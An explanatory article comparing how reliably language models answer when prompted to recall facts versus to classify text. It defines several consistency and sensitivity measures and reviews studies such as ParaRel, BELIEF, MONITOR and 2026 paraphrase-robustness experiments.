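# Prompting a language model for knowledge and prompting it to classify: which is more reliable?

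## Two uses of a prompt and how their reliability is measured

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely different words are to fill a gap in a text or to come next. The text people give it as input is called a prompt. Knowledge probing uses prompts to find out what the model learned in training, such as the city where a painter was born. Task prompting uses them to have the model do a job on a text that the user supplies, such as marking a message as angry or a post as hateful.

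In both uses, two prompts that mean the same thing to a human reader can produce different answers from the same model. A researcher who labels 100,000 posts with one prompt may wonder whether a slightly different prompt would have produced a different dataset, and someone who looks up a fact may wonder whether rewording the question would have changed the answer. The reliability of the two uses is awkward to compare because they usually differ in several ways at once and because reliability can be measured in more than one way.

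### Pretraining, prompts and fine-tuning

Developers first pretrain a model by hiding parts of a very large body of text and having the model predict them. After each prediction, they adjust the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right word more probable next time. Nobody has to label the text, since it already contains the answers. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of prompting methods, describes two common kinds of pretrained model. A masked model such as BERT predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it, so its prompts are often sentences with a gap. A left-to-right model such as GPT-3 predicts each word from only the words before it, so its prompts stop where the answer should begin.

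Fine-tuning trains a model further on examples of a particular task. It usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. Fine-tuning makes a lasting change to the model's weights, while a prompt leaves them unchanged and influences only the text it belongs to. Because the model uses the same weights for every later prompt, fine-tuning on one task can also damage its performance on others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

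### How an answer comes out of each kind of prompt

The fact query "Seinfeld premiered on [blank]" comes from a benchmark in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021). The model scores every word in its vocabulary as a filler for the blank, and the highest-scoring word is its answer. That word may be useless to the researcher even if it fits the sentence, as "Thursday" would here, because it is not a television network. Elazar and colleagues therefore consider only words that are the correct answer for some subject of the same relation. For a question about birthplaces, the candidates are places such as Paris, London and Tokyo.

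Now take the classification prompt "Does this text express anger?", followed by a message. The model has no built-in output called "angry", so somebody must decide which words will stand for which labels. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, give this step a simple formal description. A *pattern* P turns the input text x into a prompt with one gap. A *verbalizer* v assigns a word to each label l, say "Yes" to angry and "No" to not angry. The score of a label is the score M that the model gives to its word in the gap:

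s(l | x) = M( v(l) | P(x) )

A standard function, the softmax, then converts the scores into probabilities over the permitted labels:

q(l | x) = exp( s(l | x) ) / Σ exp( s(l′ | x) ), with the sum over all permitted labels l′

If "Yes" scores 2 and "No" scores 1, the probability of "angry" is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73. The calculation leaves out every other word in the vocabulary, however high its score.

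Prompting for knowledge and prompting to classify work in much the same way and differ mainly in what the predicted words stand for. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AUTOPROMPT*, used the same masked models for both without changing any weights. To retrieve facts, they took the entity's name directly from the model's prediction. To classify sentiment, they added up the probabilities of several words for each label, because no single word means "positive review".

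Newer models usually write out their answer. In free generation, the model writes freely and software then looks for a permitted label in the output. In forced choice, software calculates the probability the model assigns to each permitted label and picks the most probable one.

### Trained on the task and still prompted

A "downstream" task is one to which researchers apply a pretrained model. In "downstream fine-tuned classification", they first train that model further on labelled examples of the classification task. The phrase covers two arrangements, only one of which includes a prompt that can be reworded.

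In the older arrangement, which Liu and colleagues call promptless fine-tuning, developers attach a small output layer to the pretrained model, with one output per label, and train the whole network. The user enters a text and gets a label, and there is no instruction to paraphrase. In the other arrangement, which they call fixed-prompt LM tuning, each training example sits inside a prompt and the model learns to produce the right label word. If the correct label is "angry" and the model gives it the probability 0.73 from above, the training loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, and training adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Schick and Schütze use both arrangements. They fine-tune one model per pattern, use these models to label a large set of unlabelled texts, and train a final classifier without a prompt on the result.

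The arrangement that matters for rewording is the prompted one. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, provides a clean instance. Choi trained models to decide whether a passage is relevant to a search query, always under one fixed instruction, and then tested them under ten other instructions with the same meaning. One of the ten simply begins "Does the passage answer the query?"; another spells the decision out over several sentences. (Choi used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen. The combined model behaves as one with altered weights, so it counts as fine-tuned.)

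Fine-tuning a classifier with a single instruction could make it either less or more sensitive to the instruction's wording. The fine-tuned model carries information about the task in its weights, so it should rely less on the instruction. But a model that saw one instruction thousands of times might also come to depend on that exact string. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

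### Between an untouched model and a trained classifier

Many practical uses fall between a raw pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. Brown and colleagues distinguish them by how many solved examples the prompt contains. A zero-shot prompt has only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one solved example, and a few-shot prompt adds more, typically 10 to 100 in their experiments with GPT-3. None of these changes the model's weights, and they call what the model does with the material in the prompt "in-context learning". Wording matters most in a zero-shot prompt because only the instruction specifies the task. Brown and colleagues concede that zero-shot prompting can be "unfairly hard", because even a person asked for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash would not know what columns to put in it.

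Labelled examples can also be used to choose the prompt. The method of Shin and colleagues searches automatically for words that raise accuracy on training data, and the results can look very strange. Their best template for judging film reviews with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, puts the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the gap. It reached 91.4% accuracy on the test set, against 85.2% for a sensible prompt written by hand. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) replaces the words with a "soft prompt", a short sequence of trainable numbers placed in front of the input, while the model stays frozen. For a model with 11 billion weights, a soft prompt five units long has 20,480 numbers to train. A soft prompt cannot be paraphrased, so questions about rewording apply only to any ordinary text around it.

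A model trained on one task can also be used for another. For example, a model fine-tuned for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, can be used to label anger. The model is given a message as the first sentence and "This text expresses anger" as the second, and its output on whether the second follows from the first serves as the label. Fine-tuning has changed the model's weights, but it was never trained on labelled examples of anger.

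| Arrangement | Weights changed by labelled examples? | Labelled examples of this task | Wording the user can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | No | None | The whole instruction |
| Few-shot prompt | No | A few, in the prompt | Instruction and examples |
| Searched prompt | No | Used to choose the words | Little, since the exact words matter |
| Soft prompt | No, only the prompt's own numbers | Used in training | Only surrounding text |
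| Model reused from another task | Yes, on the other task | None | The sentence that expresses the label |
| Fine-tuned and prompted | Yes, on this task | Used in training | The whole instruction |
| Fine-tuned with an output layer | Yes, on this task | Used in training | None |

The "No" in the first rows needs qualifying because most models that people prompt today have been through instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many different tasks phrased as instructions. Choi's starting models were instruction-tuned too. They are zero-shot classifiers of search relevance, but instruction tuning has changed their weights since pretraining.

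### Three differences in one comparison

A typical knowledge probe differs from a typical fine-tuned classifier in three ways. It is used to retrieve a fact rather than to judge a given text, its possible answers are open-ended rather than limited to perhaps two labels, and it relies on the pretrained weights without further training. If the classifier turns out to be steadier, any of these differences could be the reason.

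Each can vary without the others. A factual question can have a limited set of answers, as with the candidate lists of Elazar and colleagues or the four options in a multiple-choice quiz. A judgement can be open, as when Liu and colleagues suggest following "I missed the bus today." with "I felt so" and a gap. Shin and colleagues obtained judgements from models without changing their weights. Weights can also be changed for factual tasks. In *Quantifying Adaptability in Pre-trained Language Models with 500 Tasks*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) adapted T5-base to factual relations between people and things and to lexical relations such as synonymy, once by fine-tuning all the weights and once by training only a soft prompt.

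The number of possible answers can by itself produce a large apparent gap in consistency. If a model picks among the possible answers at random with equal probability, its answers to two wordings of the same prompt will match half the time when there are two labels and 2% of the time when there are 50 cities. The model is equally useless in both cases, but a simple count of matching answers makes it look 25 times as consistent on the two-label task.

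A fair comparison would change one of the three and keep the other two constant. A researcher could ask the same model, without fine-tuning, both factual and judgement questions with two permitted answers each, or could test one classifier on one task before and after fine-tuning, as Choi does. Rewordings of a prompt should also change only one thing at a time. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026), an evaluation of small language models, uses a sentiment prompt in which only the opening instruction line changes. The text, the demand for a one-word answer (positive or negative) and the closing answer cue stay the same, so a different answer must come from the instruction line.

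Even varying one factor at a time may not give an answer that holds for every task, since the factors can interact. Li and colleagues found that on new examples of simple relations, full fine-tuning narrowly beat soft prompts, with 46.9% accuracy against 42.6%. The gap was wider on tasks that chain relations together, such as finding the occupation of someone's father, where accuracy was 39.5% against 28.1%. These figures don't directly measure the effect of rewording, but they give reason to doubt that changing a model's weights has the same effect on every task.

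### Measures of reliability

All the measures start from a paraphrase set, which is several wordings of a prompt that are meant to ask for the same thing. The wordings sometimes differ in meaning, so a model can change its answer between them without making a mistake. For example, if a text quotes somebody else's angry outburst, a careful reader might answer yes to "Does this text express anger?" and no to "Is the writer angry?"

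Suppose there are N items, which may be texts or facts, and K wordings. *Pairwise consistency* compares the answers two wordings at a time. K wordings form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and for each item

consistency = (pairs of wordings with the same answer) / ( K(K − 1)/2 )

The overall score is the average over items. Elazar and colleagues use this measure for facts, but only for relations with one right answer. Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria, so a model that gives Albania for one wording and Bulgaria for the other has not contradicted itself.

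The *majority share* takes the most common answer to each item and asks how many of the K wordings produced it:

majority share = (wordings that give the most common answer) / K

The majority share is always at least as high as pairwise consistency. If two out of three wordings produce the label "angry" and the third produces a different one, the majority share is 2/3, but only one of the three pairs of wordings agrees. With two labels and three wordings, the majority share cannot fall below 2/3, so it should never be compared directly with a pairwise figure from another study.

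*Instruction sensitivity* works on scores instead of individual answers. Let m₁ to m_K be the model's score, for example its accuracy, under each wording, and let m̄ be their average. Then

S = √( Σ (m_k − m̄)² / (K − 1) )

which is the ordinary sample standard deviation. Choi uses exactly this. A low S means that the total score barely moves when the wording changes.

*Chance-corrected agreement* comes from the study of human annotators. It has the form

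κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect if answers were independent draws at the observed label frequencies. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), survey the main variants, which differ in how they calculate p_e. Applied to prompts, the idea is to treat each wording as if it were an annotator. The documentation of GATE, a toolkit for text annotation, notes that with more than two annotators the usual observed agreement is the average over all pairs, which is pairwise consistency under another name. For p_e one can pool the answers from all wordings, find the share p_c of each label c, and add up the squares: p_e = Σ p_c².

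The correction matters most when one label is rare. Suppose a model labels 5% of posts as hateful under each of two prompt wordings. By chance, the two sets of labels would agree on 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905 of the posts. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.05. Almost all of the agreement is on posts that the model would label harmless with nearly any prompt.

Terms for reliability vary between papers. In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) define "sensitivity" as the spread of a model's answers to one text over many rewordings of the prompt, on a scale from 0 (always the same label) to 1 (all labels equally often). They calculate it using entropy, without needing the correct labels. They use "consistency" to mean how similar the answers are for different texts of the same class. A classifier whose answers never change with the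 wording could still have low consistency.

### Five texts, three wordings

An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. A person labels five short texts as angry or not angry, and a model classifies each text using three wordings of the question.

| Text | Human label | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Pairs that agree | Majority share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Third late train this week. Unbelievable." | angry | not angry | angry | angry | 1 of 3 | 2/3 |
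| "Great, another fee." | angry | angry | not angry | angry | 1 of 3 | 2/3 |
| "I can't believe you came all this way!" | not angry | not angry | not angry | angry | 1 of 3 | 2/3 |
| "Never contact me again." | angry | angry | angry | angry | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| "The shop opens at nine." | not angry | not angry | not angry | not angry | 3 of 3 | 1 |

Each wording gets four of the five texts right, so accuracy is always 80% and instruction sensitivity is zero. But each wording gets a different text wrong, so the answer for three of the five texts depends on which wording the user chose. A report that gave only the average accuracy and its standard deviation would make this classifier look perfectly stable.

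Pairwise consistency reflects this, at (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.60. The majority share is 0.80. The chance correction uses the overall split of 8 "angry" and 7 "not angry" answers, which gives p_e = (8/15)² + (7/15)² ≈ 0.502 and κ = (0.60 − 0.502)/(1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.20. Four defensible measures of the same 15 answers therefore give results ranging from perfect to poor.

If accuracy differs by ten points between two wordings, at least a tenth of the answers must have changed, so a high instruction sensitivity (S) always means that answers flipped. Answers can also flip when S is low. S may be enough for someone who wants a classifier's overall error rate, but a person whose own message was classified has more reason to care about the flips.

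### Reliable and wrong

None of this shows that an answer is right. In the example, a program that called every text "not angry" would be 100% consistent and 40% accurate. Elazar and colleagues include such a program as a baseline for their fact queries. It always gives the most common answer for the relation, so it is perfectly consistent, but it is right 23.1% of the time. Chance correction reveals the problem, because with only one answer in use, p_e equals 1 and κ is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A stricter score from the same paper combines consistency and accuracy by counting an item as correct only if the answer is right under every wording. In the five-text example that score is 40%, half the accuracy of any single wording.

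Accuracy and consistency are separate properties, but they constrain each other. If two wordings are each right on a share a of the items, they must agree on at least 2a − 1 of them, because in the worst case their errors do not overlap. This minimum is 60% at 80% accuracy, as in the example, 90% at 95% accuracy, and zero at 50%. An easy classification task will therefore show higher raw consistency than a hard set of factual questions even if the wording affects both in the same way, so a comparison that leaves out accuracy may only show which task was easier.

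Accuracy is a doubtful measure for a subjective task, on which careful people can reasonably disagree, because there may be no single right label to compare with. Consistency can still be computed because it doesn't depend on having correct labels.

### The scoring procedure as a source of variation

Some of the variation that researchers have attributed to models comes from how the researchers extract answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates when the researchers scored it by the likelihood of the answer options. The standard deviation fell to 0.005 when they let the model write its answer and had a second language model check it against the correct one.

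The same paper also reports how often the verdict on a question, right or wrong, was identical under all 12 templates. In a sample that human annotators checked, this held for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions but only 52% of those on GPQA Diamond, a much harder science test, although the standard deviation was low on both. This is a strict measure, because one differing verdict is enough to fail it. Still, as in the five-text example, the total score stayed steady while the verdicts on individual questions changed.

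Choi's experiments show that the scoring procedure can also affect the apparent result of fine-tuning. On a product-search task, an 8-billion-weight model that wrote its labels freely had an instruction sensitivity of 0.0121 before training and 0.0141 or 0.0171 after it, depending on the training instruction. Under forced choice, the sensitivity was 0.0136 before training and 0.0119 or 0.0138 after it. Average accuracy was nearly the same under both procedures, and more than 99.8% of the freely written answers were valid labels, so formatting errors do not explain the discrepancy. The differences of a few thousandths are too small to prove much about fine-tuning, but they reverse the sign of its effect for one of the training instructions. Forced choice gave lower sensitivity for the trained models here, but likelihood scoring produced the large swings that Hua and colleagues saw, so neither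 procedure is safer by default. A study that scored its fact queries one way and its classifier the other would add a fourth difference to the three it already has.

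## Experiments that ask for the same fact in different words

To test whether a model's factual answers depend on wording, researchers write several sentences that express the same fact with the answer missing, and check whether the model fills the gap the same way each time. The facts usually come from Wikidata, a public database that stores them as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Barack Obama, place of birth, Honolulu). A single sentence pattern with slots for the subject and the object can test hundreds of facts.

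These experiments all test recall of facts. Most let the model answer freely or choose from a long list of candidates, and most use models that were not trained on the questions. They measure how much rewording affects recall, but a comparison with classification also needs evidence from classifiers.

### The search for the best prompt

Petroni and colleagues released LAMA, an early benchmark of this kind, in 2019. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes LAMA's main part as 41 relations with up to 1,000 subject-object pairs each, but only one handwritten prompt per relation. The model gets credit for a fact if it ranks the right object first out of its whole vocabulary.

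Jiang and colleagues argued that the resulting score is only a lower bound on what a model knows, because the model may have learned a fact from sentences that look nothing like the prompt. BERT's first choice to complete "DirectX is developed by" was Intel, but it changed to Microsoft, the right answer, when they replaced "developed" with "created".

"How Can We Know What Language Models Know?" gathered more prompts in two ways. It took the words that connect the subject and object of a known fact in Wikipedia sentences mentioning both, and it translated prompts into German and back. Picking the prompt that did best on a separate set of training facts raised the accuracy of BERT-base from 31.1% to 34.1%, and combining the answers from several prompts raised it to 39.6%. With BERT-large, a bigger version, the best single prompts raised accuracy from 32.3% to 39.4%.

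In 2020, Shin and colleagues followed with AutoPrompt, an automatic search that produces strange strings of words as prompts. These retrieved facts better than either handwritten or mined prompts. Both projects optimised the wording of prompts, and their gains show that wording matters. But comparing a handwritten prompt with the best one found doesn't measure how often an ordinary rewording would change the answer.

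### ParaRel

Elazar and colleagues built a benchmark, ParaRel, to measure this. It has 328 patterns for 38 relations, with 2 to 20 patterns per relation and an average of 8.63. They began with LAMA's prompts, added those of Jiang and colleagues that were true paraphrases, searched Wikipedia for more, and wrote others themselves. Graduate students checked a sample, accepting 95.5% of the intended paraphrases and rejecting 98.3% of the deliberate mismatches.

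The consistency scores cover the 31 relations with a single right answer. Restricting the model to candidate answers makes the task easier than LAMA's. All figures in the table are percentages, averaged over relations.

| Model | Right with LAMA's wording | Same answer to two wordings | Right under every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.8 | 58.5 | 27.0 |
| BERT-large | 48.1 | 61.1 | 29.5 |
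| BERT-large, whole-word masking | 48.7 | 60.9 | 29.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 39.0 | 52.1 | 16.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2 | 56.3 | 22.5 |
| ALBERT-base | 29.8 | 49.8 | 16.7 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7 | 52.1 | 23.8 |
| Always the commonest answer | 23.1 | 100.0 | 23.1 |

BERT-large, the most consistent of the seven models, gave the same answer to two wordings of the same fact only 61.1% of the time. It got 48.1% of the facts right with LAMA's wording but only 29.5% right with every wording, so nearly two in five of the answers it got right with LAMA's wording were wrong with at least one other.

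The program in the last row gives the most common answer regardless of wording, so the share of facts it gets right under every wording equals its accuracy, 23.1%. RoBERTa-base, RoBERTa-large and ALBERT-base are more accurate than the program, but each gets a smaller share of facts right under every wording.

BERT-large correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with Amsterdam, but it completed "Adriaan Pauw is native to" with Madagascar and a third wording with Luxembourg. It also wrongly named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger in all three wordings that Elazar and colleagues print.

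Models answer more consistently on facts they can retrieve. BERT-large gave the right object under at least one wording for 65.7% of the facts, and its consistency on those was 65.2%, compared with 48.1% on the rest. Some of the inconsistency therefore arises because the model has no stored answer, so its output depends mostly on the wording. The true gap may be wider, because a fact counts as retrieved even if the model got it right by chance under only one wording. The answers for such a fact are inconsistent by definition, which lowers the 65.2%.

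BERT-large's consistency also depended on the kind of fact: it was 92% for capital cities and 44% for who owns what. Even when two patterns shared their main words and grammatical structure, and differed only in things like tense or word order, its consistency was 78.7%.

### Training and consistency

Ordinary pretraining does not reward a model for giving the same answer when a question is reworded. Elazar and colleagues point out that Wikipedia and Reddit may contradict each other and differ in style, so a model can predict both well by matching its answer to the style. Consistency also does not rise steadily with more training text. In RoBERTa models that other researchers had trained on increasing amounts of text, they measured consistency of 37.1% after one million tokens (words or pieces of words), 29.8% after ten million, 31.5% after 100 million and 50.6% after one billion. The model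 trained on one million tokens was also much smaller than the rest and was right only 11.2% of the time.

They did not expect fine-tuning on an ordinary task to solve the problem. Task datasets are usually small and do not contain the same example in several wordings, so a model cannot learn from them that the wordings are equivalent. If that is right, a fine-tuned classifier should be inconsistent in the same way as the model it started from. But this is a prediction, and it fits fact queries better than classification, because the wording of a fact query identifies the fact, whereas a fine-tuned classifier may hardly need its instruction.

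Consistency can improve if the training aims at it directly. Elazar and colleagues added a penalty for every pair of wordings n and m of the same fact:

penalty = Σ [ D(Qₙ ‖ Qₘ) + D(Qₘ ‖ Qₙ) ]

Here Qₙ is the model's probability distribution over the candidate answers under wording n, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. They trained BERT-base on three relations with this penalty plus the usual word-prediction loss, and tested it on 25 other relations. The model's consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, and the share of facts it got right under every wording rose from 27.3% to 33.2%.

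Without the word-prediction loss, consistency rose to 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%, well below the 24.4% scored on the same relations by the program that always gives the most common answer. A model trained only for consistency can achieve it by losing the information that distinguishes one subject from another. The benefit of the full method also did not carry over to SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. After further fine-tuning on SQuAD, the more consistent model did no better on paraphrased questions than ordinary BERT.

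### Prompts that carry the answer

An optimised prompt can score highly even when the model doesn't know the facts. More than half of the answers for the relation "native language" in LAMA are French, and Jiang and colleagues found that always giving the most common answer scores 22.0% across the benchmark. A prompt search that rewards accuracy on similarly skewed training facts may choose words that make "French" likely whoever the subject is. Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Model Knowledge*, credit this objection to Cao and colleagues (2021), who argued that "better" prompts overfit the distribution of the test answers. The same bias can inflate consistency, because two prompts that both favour French will agree even if the model recalls nothing.

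One of several controls that can separate recall from this kind of help is to replace the subject with meaningless text such as "N/A". Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) did this in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* and recorded which answers still looked likely. For the relation "instance of", the answer "science" had an average probability of 8.3% across all patterns, but 52.8% under the pattern "[Y] contains [X] as one of its elements", where X is the subject and Y is the missing answer. That pattern favours "science" even without a subject.

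As another control, Jiang and colleagues also calculated accuracy separately for each distinct answer and then averaged the results, so that French counts no more than a language with a single speaker in the data. The program that always gives the most common answer then scores 2.2% instead of 22.0%, and a prompt can no longer gain much by favouring one frequent answer. A stricter control repeats the whole prompt search on a model with random weights. That model has learned no facts, so any accuracy must come from the training examples used in the search.

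Sometimes the subject's name reveals the answer instead. A model can guess from the name that Nissan makes the Nissan Livina Geniss, yet BERT-large answered Renault under two of the three wordings that Elazar and colleagues show for this car. LAMA-UHN, a harder version of LAMA, leaves out facts that can be guessed from the subject's name.

The objection applies less to ParaRel than to a searched prompt, because people wrote its patterns or checked them for meaning and did not select them for accuracy. But a pattern that looks neutral can still favour certain answers, and if two patterns favour different answers, the model will seem inconsistent about the fact.

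### Hundreds of wordings, and a few examples

ParaRel's patterns are sometimes similar to one another, and the models it tested are small by later standards. Zhao and colleagues addressed both limits with a set of benchmarks called BELIEF. They wrote five patterns for each of 41 relations, had GPT-4 reword each pattern 19 times, and removed poor results by hand. They also varied the subject's name. This gave 6.5 million prompts for 24,643 questions, or more than 260 wordings per question.

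They tested Llama 2 first with only an instruction to fill the gap, then with four solved examples of different kinds in the prompt. The table gives accuracy followed by pairwise consistency, both in per cent, for the pretrained 7-billion-parameter model and its instruction-tuned version.

| What the prompt contains | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 33.9 / 12.7 | 29.3 / 11.5 |
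| Four facts of any kind | 48.2 / 23.1 | 43.3 / 21.3 |
| Four facts with the same relation | 62.9 / 37.5 | 55.8 / 33.4 |
| Four facts with the same relation and pattern | 66.2 / 41.6 | 59.0 / 36.9 |

Examples helped a great deal, and the closer they were to the question, the more they helped. Part of the gain came from getting the model to answer in the right format. The task required one-word answers, and fewer than half of the pretrained model's answers met that requirement when it had only an instruction, compared with 93% when it had examples in the same pattern.

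Instruction tuning lowered both accuracy and consistency in every row. In the most favourable setting, it also lowered consistency for the 13- and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 2. These results are evidence about the effect of changing a model's weights, and they fit the expectation of Elazar and colleagues that training without equivalent wordings does not produce consistency. They do not show whether training a classifier would have the same effect, because instruction tuning is not training on the task being tested.

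The low consistency figures partly reflect how Zhao and colleagues measured consistency. They accept several right answers to many questions, such as both guitar and piano for an instrument that John Lennon played, but they count guitar and piano as a disagreement when measuring consistency. Llama 3 with 70 billion weights was 82.1% accurate in the most favourable setting, so two wordings of a question must both produce right answers at least 64% of the time, yet its measured consistency was only 46.4%. Many of the disagreements are therefore pairs of correct answers, and the BELIEF figures are not directly comparable with ParaRel's.

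BELIEF also includes a measure that avoids this problem. Zhao and colleagues picked one wording at random for each fact, calculated the accuracy, and repeated this 50,000 times. For pretrained Llama 2, the standard deviation of the accuracy was 3.0 percentage points with only an instruction and 0.4 points with four examples in the same pattern. The examples made overall accuracy much steadier, although many individual answers still varied.

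The choice of pattern made a large difference when the prompt had no examples. Llama 3 with 8 billion weights averaged 34.3% over all patterns, but reached 71.0% with the best pattern for each relation. With four examples in the same pattern, the average was 72.7% and the best 77.3%. If a fact counted as known whenever at least one wording retrieved it, the score was about 87% in both settings. This figure is generous, because a model given hundreds of attempts can get some answers right by luck, but it shows that no one pattern is best for all facts.

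### A gap, a question or a true-or-false statement

A query can vary in form as well as wording. Wang and colleagues gave 12 models the same facts as sentences to complete, questions to answer, and statements to mark true or false, with seven wordings of each form. On facts about which country a place is in, Vicuna-7b was right 34.9% of the time when it completed a sentence and 73.3% of the time when it answered a question.

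The true-or-false form turns recall into a choice between two answers, so it helps test whether a small set of labels is enough to make a model reliable. One small model, BLOOMZ-1b1, correctly judged 99.89% of the false statements but only 0.11% of the true ones, because it answered "false" almost every time. Like the most-common-answer program, it would look consistent without any knowledge of geography.

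The main contribution of Wang and colleagues is a score called MONITOR, which works with probabilities instead of final answers. Two models may both say that the official language of Haiti is French, while one of them comes much closer to changing its answer when the question changes. For each fact, the method first finds the probability p of the right answer when that answer stands in front of the question as a hint. It then takes two average distances from p. F is the average distance to the probability of the right answer under each rewording without the hint, and I is the average distance when a wrong answer stands in front of the question instead. The score over all facts is

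MONITOR = Σ √( 0.33·F² + 0.33·I² + 0.33·F·I ) / Σ p

A lower MONITOR score is better. Across 20 relations and 210,158 prompts, scores ranged from 0.479 for LLaMA with 30 billion weights to 0.747 for Galactica with 1.3 billion. MONITOR can distinguish models with similar accuracy. On facts about which languages people speak, Vicuna-13b and WizardLM-13b were 93.1% and 92.0% accurate with the basic prompt, but their MONITOR scores were 0.190 and 0.425. WizardLM-13b's accuracy also varied more across prompts, with a standard deviation of 9.0 points, against 5.8 for Vicuna-13b.

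MONITOR combines sensitivity to wording with ignorance and susceptibility to misleading hints, which helps to explain its strong correlation with average accuracy (−0.846). If a model has never learned a fact, the right answer has a high probability with the hint and a low probability under every rewording without it. F is then large, even if the model gives the same wrong answer each time.

### Deciding whether a model knows

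Some researchers want to know whether a model has the answer at all, so that it can decline to reply when it doesn't. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), who are not the group behind BELIEF, tested six methods for this. One reads the probability of the model's answer, another asks the model how confident it is, and a third adds "none of the above" to the options. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the academic benchmark MMLU and 1,000 from HellaSwag, which covers everyday situations.

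The researchers inserted spaces, added typing errors, shuffled the options or put one solved example in front, but did not paraphrase the questions. None of these changes should affect what the model knows. Each method sorts the questions into known and unknown. For each group, the researchers divided the number of questions that both of two prompt versions put there by the number that at least one of them did. They then combined the two ratios with a harmonic mean, which is low if either ratio is low.

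On MMLU, prompt changes that didn't add a solved example gave scores from 0.27 to 0.86. Adding an example could lower the score to 0.04, as it did when Mistral-7B was asked whether it needed more information to answer. In that case, the two versions of the prompt led to the same verdict on 79% of the questions, but only 2% of the questions that either version marked as unknown were marked by both. Most of the agreement came from questions that neither version marked as unknown, just as most agreement on rare labels such as hate speech comes from examples without the label.

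The methods also gave conflicting results. With Mistral-7B, two of them, asking for confidence and adding a "none of the above" option, gave the same verdict on 54% of MMLU questions and 7% of HellaSwag questions. A claim that a model "knows" something can therefore depend on which test the researcher uses, even when the question, the model and the wording stay the same.

### Measurements from 2026

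The ParaRel figures are for BERT and related models, so they don't show how reliable current systems are. The 2026 studies cover much newer models, up to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, but not the flagship models of late 2026.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on questions with open answers. Two of their datasets, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, are factual. SimpleQA consists of difficult questions with short answers, and TruthfulQA includes many questions that invite common misconceptions. A language model paraphrased the questions, and automatic checks removed paraphrases that were near-copies or changed the meaning. Human annotators agreed with those checks on 97% of the SimpleQA pairs and 98% of the TruthfulQA pairs. The models answered without random sampling. The table gives the percentage of questions each model got right.

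| Model and dataset | Original wording | Every wording | At least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | 25.0 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8 | 7.6 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 58.5 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 56.6 | 40.2 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, TruthfulQA | 65.2 | 44.1 | 75.5 |

GPT-4.1's average accuracy on SimpleQA fell only slightly, from 38.3% with the original wording to 37.4% across all wordings. But it failed to answer correctly at least one paraphrase of about a third of the questions it had originally gotten right.

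A model can also appear consistent because it declines to answer. Llama 3.1 8B declined 95.9% of the SimpleQA questions in their original wording. Each response was graded correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the model's most common grade for a question across wordings differed from its original grade in only 2.6% of cases, compared with 13.9% for GPT-4.1. These grades also miss some changes, because two different wrong answers both count as incorrect.

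Random variation could in principle explain such flips. In a follow-up, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (*Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, 2026) turned on sampling and compared repeated answers to one wording with answers to different wordings. In 11 of the 12 combinations of four models and three datasets, changing the wording altered correctness more often than repeating the question did. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% for rewording and 6.6% for repetition. The exception was Llama 3.1 on SimpleQA, which answered only about 1% of the questions correctly, so there were few correct answers that rewording could turn into wrong ones.

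In the follow-up, the effect of wording also varied with the choice of questions. For the median model, the outcome depended on the wording for 55% of the questions in TruthfulQA, 37% in MMLU and only 6% in SimpleQA. The last figure is low because most models fail most SimpleQA questions however they are phrased, so questions that are too hard can make recall look stable.

Letting a model reason before it answers has mixed effects. In the July study by Faghih and colleagues, Qwen3-32B answered 69.8% of TruthfulQA questions correctly under every wording with reasoning and 44.1% without it, although the two sets of graded questions were not identical. In the October follow-up, reasoning reduced the share of MMLU questions that Qwen3 models answered correctly under every wording by an average of 10.9 percentage points across six model sizes.

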